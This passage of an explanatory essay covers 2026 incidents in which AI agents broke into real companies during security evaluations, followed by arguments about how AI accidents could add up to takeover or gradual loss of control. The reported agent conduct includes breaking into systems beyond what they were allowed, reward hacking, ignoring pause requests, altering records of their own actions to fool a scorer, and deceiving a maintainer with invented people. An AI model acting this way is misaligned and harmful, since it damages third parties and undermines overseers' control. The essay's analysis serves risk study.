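The harm was real but limited. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and a small amount of other private data. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later amended its first statement to report limited use of four accounts on other companies' services.

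### Three flaws at once

Several set-up flaws made the break-in possible, including the shared package service, the impossible tasks and the lack of anyone watching. These flaws don't explain why the agents took the opportunity. The instructions allowed the agents to use only one particular weakness to get the flag, but the agents spent days trying to get around this rule.

That was a goal flaw, and OpenAI traced it to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on. In the reward hacking experiments described earlier, researchers had deliberately chosen the bad examples, but here the cheating arose and spread during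 a company's ordinary training.

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a capability flaw, since it made them worse at getting the score they wanted, but it also made them more harmful. If they had understood the scorer, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and left Hugging Face alone. So a capability flaw doesn't always make a system with a bad goal safer, although losing days to a misunderstanding like this one would badly set back an AI attempting a takeover.

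METR's reading of the agents' reasoning found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help one another. Fortune (2026), which quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", had suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR's later findings don't support that suggestion.

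### How well the agents worked together

The agents were partly organised. One with a large budget took over the work of another whose budget was running out, and assigned hundreds of jobs to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also invented rules for who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they invented a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

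The agents also interfered with each other's work. Some ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another stopped because it thought the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few agents read the board, decided that the others were doing something wrong, and refused to join.

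This resembled the company board in Bales's paper, whose members can be at odds without making the company harmless. It was nothing like the expected-utility maximiser in Omohundro's argument. It also doesn't look much like Hägele and colleagues' "hot mess", which they illustrate with a reactor operator distracted by French poetry. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined the attack, and they kept at it for many hours, more like a workforce steadily pursuing the wrong thing. However, nobody has calculated error-incoherence for these agents, and hundreds of agents reading the same messages aren't independent attempts.

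The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access, passwords and information because these might be useful to the group. But self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list, was often missing. Many agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. That is still a rational way to serve a shared goal, and it might make a group of agents harder to stop than a single agent trying to protect itself.

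### Four chances to stop it

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet during training | Didn't pass this on to the people who later led the security response |
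| 27 June | Agents exploring the internal network during an ExploitGym test | Investigated, and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | A crash of the package service, with signs that someone had taken control of it | Took it offline, fixed the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

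The repair in early July accidentally wiped the message board, but fixing one weakness did little good while the agents still had a reason to look for others. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another weakness and set up a new board.

In the earlier formula for a plan of many steps, *d* was the chance that people notice a failure and stop the plan. These events show that people can notice signs of a failure without stopping it. OpenAI noticed something on four occasions, but only the last led it to shut the tests down. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

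By then the attack was over, only partly because of the defenders. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover, which isn't what one would expect from agents determined to rebel.

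On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters that day, and their activity set off the alert that finally led to a full response.

Besides fixing the weaknesses, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model and the models derived from it, and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in tests and training like these. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that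 a task is broken and stopping.

OpenAI says its improved monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the improvements after learning what to look for.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

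The main cause was a set-up flaw. The models were looking for a flag on a fictional network, and their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests, they did have access. When they couldn't reach the fictional target, or saw another way to attack it, they went out onto the internet and treated what they found as part of the game. They got in by basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. The three models responded very differently to signs that their targets were real:

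| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, one of them belonging to a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
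| An unreleased research model (one run) | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers it could see gave the year as 2026, which was correct. This capability flaw led a model that had recognized the moral problem to attack strangers.

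Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and that no model was pursuing a goal of its own. That is fair for the research model's run and partly fair for Mythos 5, though Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have. The argument is less convincing for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it also kept going in the other two. A model that gave enough weight to other people's property would at least have paused to ask.

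The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic takes this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Two of the models had only one run each, so the differences in their responses could easily be due to chance or to the different tests.

Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic might not have looked for them if OpenAI's agents hadn't attacked a company that noticed. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review and found all three incidents by the second.

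### The AI Security Institute's test

The third case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, occurred during a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July, using seven models. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without the institute's approval.

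Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference may exaggerate how often such behaviour starts independently, because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts for others, which later agents found and used.

In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI believes it deceived people because doing so was a way to complete the task.

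There were set-up flaws here too. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to think the challenge had no legitimate solution, and none explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. This makes a goal flaw more likely, though AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the people they were deceiving were part of the test.

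The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempts from succeeding.

### Proof of danger or ordinary accidents

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the proponents' reading in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI has also called it a warning shot. On this view, the objection from imperfection has failed a practical test, because the agents broke into a well-defended company without any plan to take over, even though they misunderstood their situation, quarrelled and changed their minds in surroundings full of mistakes.

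The way the models learned to cooperate also counts against part of titotal's argument, which assumes that AI will be bad at whatever nobody trained it to do. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams using an official tool, and it believes they carried this skill over to improvised channels it had never approved. Models can therefore use skills they learned for legitimate work in ways nobody wants, though breaking into computers is much closer to what these models had practised than running a worldwide conspiracy would be.

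Critics can answer that this is how people normally learn to handle a new technology. The damage was small, those responsible published what had gone wrong, and repairs and pauses followed. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That is hard to believe of the break-in, because the victim reported it to the police before anyone had identified the attacker.

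The incidents weren't isolated. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Critics are right that the harm was limited, since none of the three incidents came close to catastrophe. Their argument that people detected the failures is weaker, because Anthropic's went unnoticed for up to three months, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible.

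At least 20% of the OpenAI agents METR examined showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they made no effort to disguise their reasoning. This is some evidence against a secret plan, but it also means we can't learn from the incident how quickly people would catch agents that did try to hide from them.

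METR's conclusions have limits. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its findings. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

It is also hard to tell from these tests how AI behaves in ordinary use. The agents were working on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, without the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments itself, but a large drop is plausible.

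Whether a drop of that size is enough depends on the number of agents. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents (5%) would attack an outside system without the protections, a hundredfold reduction would leave ten. On the message board, a single agent's request for help attracted more than 50 others within a few hours. AI companies also run their newest models internally before adding all the protections that customers get, so for those models a test with the protections off may be fairly close to normal working conditions.

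## Whether accidents can add up to a takeover

The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company but didn't reduce people's control of the world. Anyone who treats such accidents as a step towards takeover has to explain how systems that make mistakes and get in each other's way could end up in charge. At least three explanations don't require an ideal agent. People might keep building flawed systems until one is capable enough to take over. They might hand decisions to AI a few at a time until they can't take them back. Or AI might cause so many smaller disasters that society never recovers, although the AI might not be in control then either.

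### Building systems until one can win

If a flawed AI fails to take over, people build a better one, until one succeeds. This argument assumes that people keep making AI more capable, that some of these systems seek control, and that people don't learn enough from failed attempts to stop later ones.

titotal thinks people would learn enough, and sorts AI systems by whether they want to take over and whether they could:

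| | Couldn't take over | Could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want to | Flawed tool | "Friendly superman" |
| Wants to | Warning shot | Human extinction or enslavement |

A flawed tool may kill people by accident or because a criminal uses it, but it isn't seeking control. A warning shot is a visible failure, or a failed takeover attempt, that leads people to strengthen their defences. titotal expects nearly all systems that seek control to fail in this way. After each failure, people learn to watch for the plan the AI tried and put more effort into giving later systems safe goals.

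In one of titotal's stories, only one AI in a million is friendly at first, and only one in a billion could take over. Most of the unfriendly AIs may wait for a better chance, but a few rebel openly and lose, and governments ban or tightly regulate the design responsible. In the next round one AI in a thousand is friendly, and later one in two. The share that could take over stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring offsets the extra computing power, so the story depends heavily on monitoring keeping up. titotal claims only that this story is much more likely than an accidental apocalypse, not that it is likely.

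titotal also allows that a weak AI may not want to take over because it can see that it would lose. This is awkward for the hope of warning shots. If AI systems try for control only once they have a good chance of getting it, they will go straight from being flawed tools to the bottom right-hand corner of the table, and nobody will get a warning.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on learning. Suppose people build 1,000 AI systems one after another, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. If the chances are independent and never change, the chance that at least one system succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But if each failure teaches people enough to halve the next system's chance, the chances are 1/1,000, 1/2,000, 1/4,000 and so on. These add up to no more than 1/500, or 0.2%, however many systems people build. Slower learning gives results in between:

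| How often people halve the risk | Chance that one of 1,000 systems takes over |
|---|---|
| Never | 63% |
| After every 100 failures | 18% |
| After every 10 failures | 2% |
| After every failure | 0.2% |

So the dispute is about how well people learn compared with how fast AI improves. If each system were twice as likely as the one before to beat the same defences, halving the risk after every failure would only keep it constant, and the total risk would again be 63%. titotal similarly argues that humanity wins if takeover gets harder faster than AI gets more capable. This could happen, for example, if 1,000 equally powerful safe AIs confronted every rogue one, since greater capability would then help the defenders too.

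The 63% figure also holds only if the systems are independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one model facing the same defences, they would probably succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be closer to 0.1%.

Takeover is more likely if the defences against it tend to fail together. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection. AI might hit a scientific limit, people might ban more powerful AI, AI's goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might detect and disable any system that tried. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail in one case out of 10,000. If they always failed together, from a single cause, all four would fail in one case out of ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for common causes of failure among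 techniques for making AI safe. For example, several techniques might work only up to a certain level of capability, so one sudden jump in capability could defeat them all.

### Why people might not learn

An AI that wants control may hide its aims until it is stronger. titotal expects some AIs to rebel too early anyway, for fear that newer AIs will overtake them, but one reader doubted that the warning from a failed rebellion would help much. Suppose an AI with a 10% chance of winning attacks now because stronger AIs are coming. The reader argued that those AIs either also have bad goals, which would leave people hardly any time to use the warning, or have good goals, in which case the danger was nearly over anyway. This argument seems too simple, because the AI could be wrong about how soon its successors will arrive, and whether they have good goals may depend on what people do after the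 warning.

People also have to interpret a failure correctly. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on more powerful AI if it is large, if an AI clearly caused it, and if a small change to the system couldn't have prevented it. People will always be tempted to blame human error, or to think they can remove the faulty feature. Anthropic, for instance, judged that its 2026 incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Accidents large enough to overcome this temptation are also less likely, and the largest might kill everyone who could learn from them.

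Accidents have turned people away from some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island helped to make new nuclear power stations very rare in the United States, although it injured nobody. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, and cars keep getting bigger. The number of deaths doesn't determine how people respond. It may matter more whether they can manage without the technology. Aeroplanes could replace airships and coal could replace nuclear power, but AI may have no substitute.

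People can also learn from accidents without banning anything, as airlines do when they change a procedure after a crash. This is probably the most common way to learn from accidents, and it works well for set-up flaws. It works less well for goal flaws. For example, after OpenAI repaired its package service, its agents soon found another weakness.

Even when people have learned a lesson, competition makes it harder to act on. A company might expect to earn $20 billion from a new system that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, so the company shouldn't release the system. But if the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its own expected cost is $1 billion, and it can still expect to profit from the release. If it holds back, a rival may release a similar system and create the same risk. *AI Survival Stories*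 compares this to a race that no runner can stop alone. Governments could change the company's incentives by making it pay for more of the damage, but they are competing with one another too.

### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

In theory, a safety measure could make matters worse by delaying the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk will make her fall from a greater height, so we shouldn't give it to her.

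They assume that AI will certainly have a serious safety failure at some point, and that the more powerful it is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. They also assume that safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have by then, and that we shouldn't do things we expect to make the world worse. It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. They present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which assumption is false. They define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the argument is about catastrophes, whether or not they are takeovers.

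The assumption that failure is certain looks doubtful. A constant risk does make failure almost certain eventually, since a 1% chance every year adds up to a 99% chance over 500 years. But if the chance were 10% in the first year and people halved it every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, and precise control is harder to achieve than random damage. Even if AI helps people improve safety as fast as the danger grows, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure. These are good reasons to expect some failures, though not to treat failure as certain.

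The argument also covers only the first failure. For example, a failure in the first year might do 1 unit of damage, and a failure in each later year 5% more than in the year before. With a 20% chance of failure every year, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.25 units. A safety measure that cuts the annual chance to 10% raises this to 1.82 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage. But if society survives its failures, it may have several, so we should care about the total damage. Over 20 years, the same measure halves the expected total from 6.6 units to 3.3.

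The paper gives its own example of this. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack a bigger one, but we obviously should save it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree, but say the AI case is less clear, because losing the village might lead people to protect the town. This is a fair point, but it depends on people learning from failures, and elsewhere they dismiss learning on the grounds that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. That doesn't follow if a fall on one climb changes what happens on the next. They admit in a note that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough first fall would put an end to climbing.

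In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause in AI development, which amounts to telling the climber to stop rather than handing over chalk. Another reader noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to control AI, so withholding chalk might not keep the climber near the ground.

The argument is most convincing for measures that conceal a flaw without removing it. For example, if developers trained a model never to mention its bad goals, they would have fewer embarrassing incidents while their systems were weak, but they would lose the warnings those incidents might have given. The argument is least convincing for measures that also reduce the damage. The paper mentions handles fixed to the rock face, which make the climb easier but also give a falling climber something to grab.

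### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how in *What failure looks like* (2019). It is easier to train AI to achieve results that people can measure than results that they really want. For instance, a police force can use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes more easily than to prevent crime. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As AI takes over more of the work, its decisions become harder to follow, and a huge number of systems come to depend on the existing measures and work against changing them. People may never be able to say exactly when they lost control.

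Christiano also described a more violent possibility, in which training produces some systems that seek influence. These systems behave well until a war or natural disaster makes people vulnerable, and then many of them fail at once.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the gradual version to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well now, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems can't function without human work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers can buy coffee because they are paid for useful work. If AI did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to supply what people want.

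The same applies to governments. A state that depends on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Even dictators need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but they might not need them if AI could do those jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to solve one of these problems will make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost their job, people would still have incomes. But they would depend completely on the government, which would no longer depend on them.

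All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and possible at varying levels of competence. Bugs would slow the process but might not stop it. If a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost another $2,000, the firm will save money by switching to an AI that costs $5,000 and makes mistakes that cost $20,000. A hospital or an airline would need a more reliable system, because mistakes there are much more expensive. To replace people in nearly every role, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, AI would have to be very capable overall, even if no single system were.

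Whether this would be a takeover depends on whether people could reverse it. They might agree to every step and still not want the result, just as a town's residents might all shop at a new supermarket for its prices and then regret losing the high street. If people tried to take back control and couldn't, AI systems would have gained lasting control against human wishes.

The strongest objection is that people would resist long before a takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people would respond. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the film and television writers who went on strike over AI and other issues in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise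 better than the Luddites did. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control of its economy, so Jedlička thinks the whole world is unlikely to follow the same gradual path. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval that redirects AI development before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that gradual scenarios need to cover resistance in more detail. But his examples show only that people resist, not that they win. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and he accepts that governments may suppress revolts and so strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues consider unrest, and argue that a state with advanced AI might predict it and stop it early. A country that rejected AI might also fall behind its rivals.

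However, the same argument gives some reason for hope. If people have influence because institutions need them, they have the most influence at the start, when AI has replaced only a few of them. Resistance would therefore be most effective then, although people will have lost the least and may see the least need for it.

### Damage that outpaces recovery

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

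She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everybody. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI in the story needs a long-term plan, and errors in AI systems make the crisis worse.

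Her argument requires that the disruptions weaken society's ability to cope, reinforce one another, and eventually cause irreversible damage. A toy calculation shows why the rate of recovery matters. Suppose society starts with a resilience of 100, each crisis removes 10 points, and society collapses when it reaches zero. If society regains 8 points before the next crisis, it collapses at the 46th. If crises come faster and it regains only 4, it collapses at the 16th. If it regains all 10 each time, it never collapses, however many crises there are. Anyone who argues that many AI accidents will add up to a collapse therefore has to show that they will come faster than society can recover.

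Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Her reply explains how a disaster could become global, but not why nobody would ever recover. Connections also helped during the pandemic, when scientists and manufacturers in many countries cooperated on vaccines. Another objection is that so many interacting causes would be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor how risks combine instead of studying each separately.

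Even if she is right about the collapse, the result would be a catastrophe, possibly an existential one, but not a takeover, because nobody, including the AI, would be in control at the end. The collapse could lead to a takeover indirectly, if a weakened society put AI in charge of restoring order or could no longer defend itself against a system that tried to take control.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their policy advice centres on resilience, which means society's ability to limit the damage from accidents and attacks and recover from them. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a faulty program or a rebellious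 AI, so people can build that protection without first settling what goals AI will have. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because relying on so few would make society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a much more speculative risk. They argue that an AI would have to do well in less important work before anyone gave it great power, and that one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. This is a good reason not to fear the dopamine drip scenario. It is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well in order to be given more power, and the agents in the 2026 incidents reached real systems without anyone deciding to give them access.

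Resilience would help in every scenario described here, and it is easier to agree on than a theory of what AI wants. But it helps largely by letting people repair the damage and do better next time. They couldn't do that after a takeover, so resilience can protect them from one only if it stops smaller failures from escalating.
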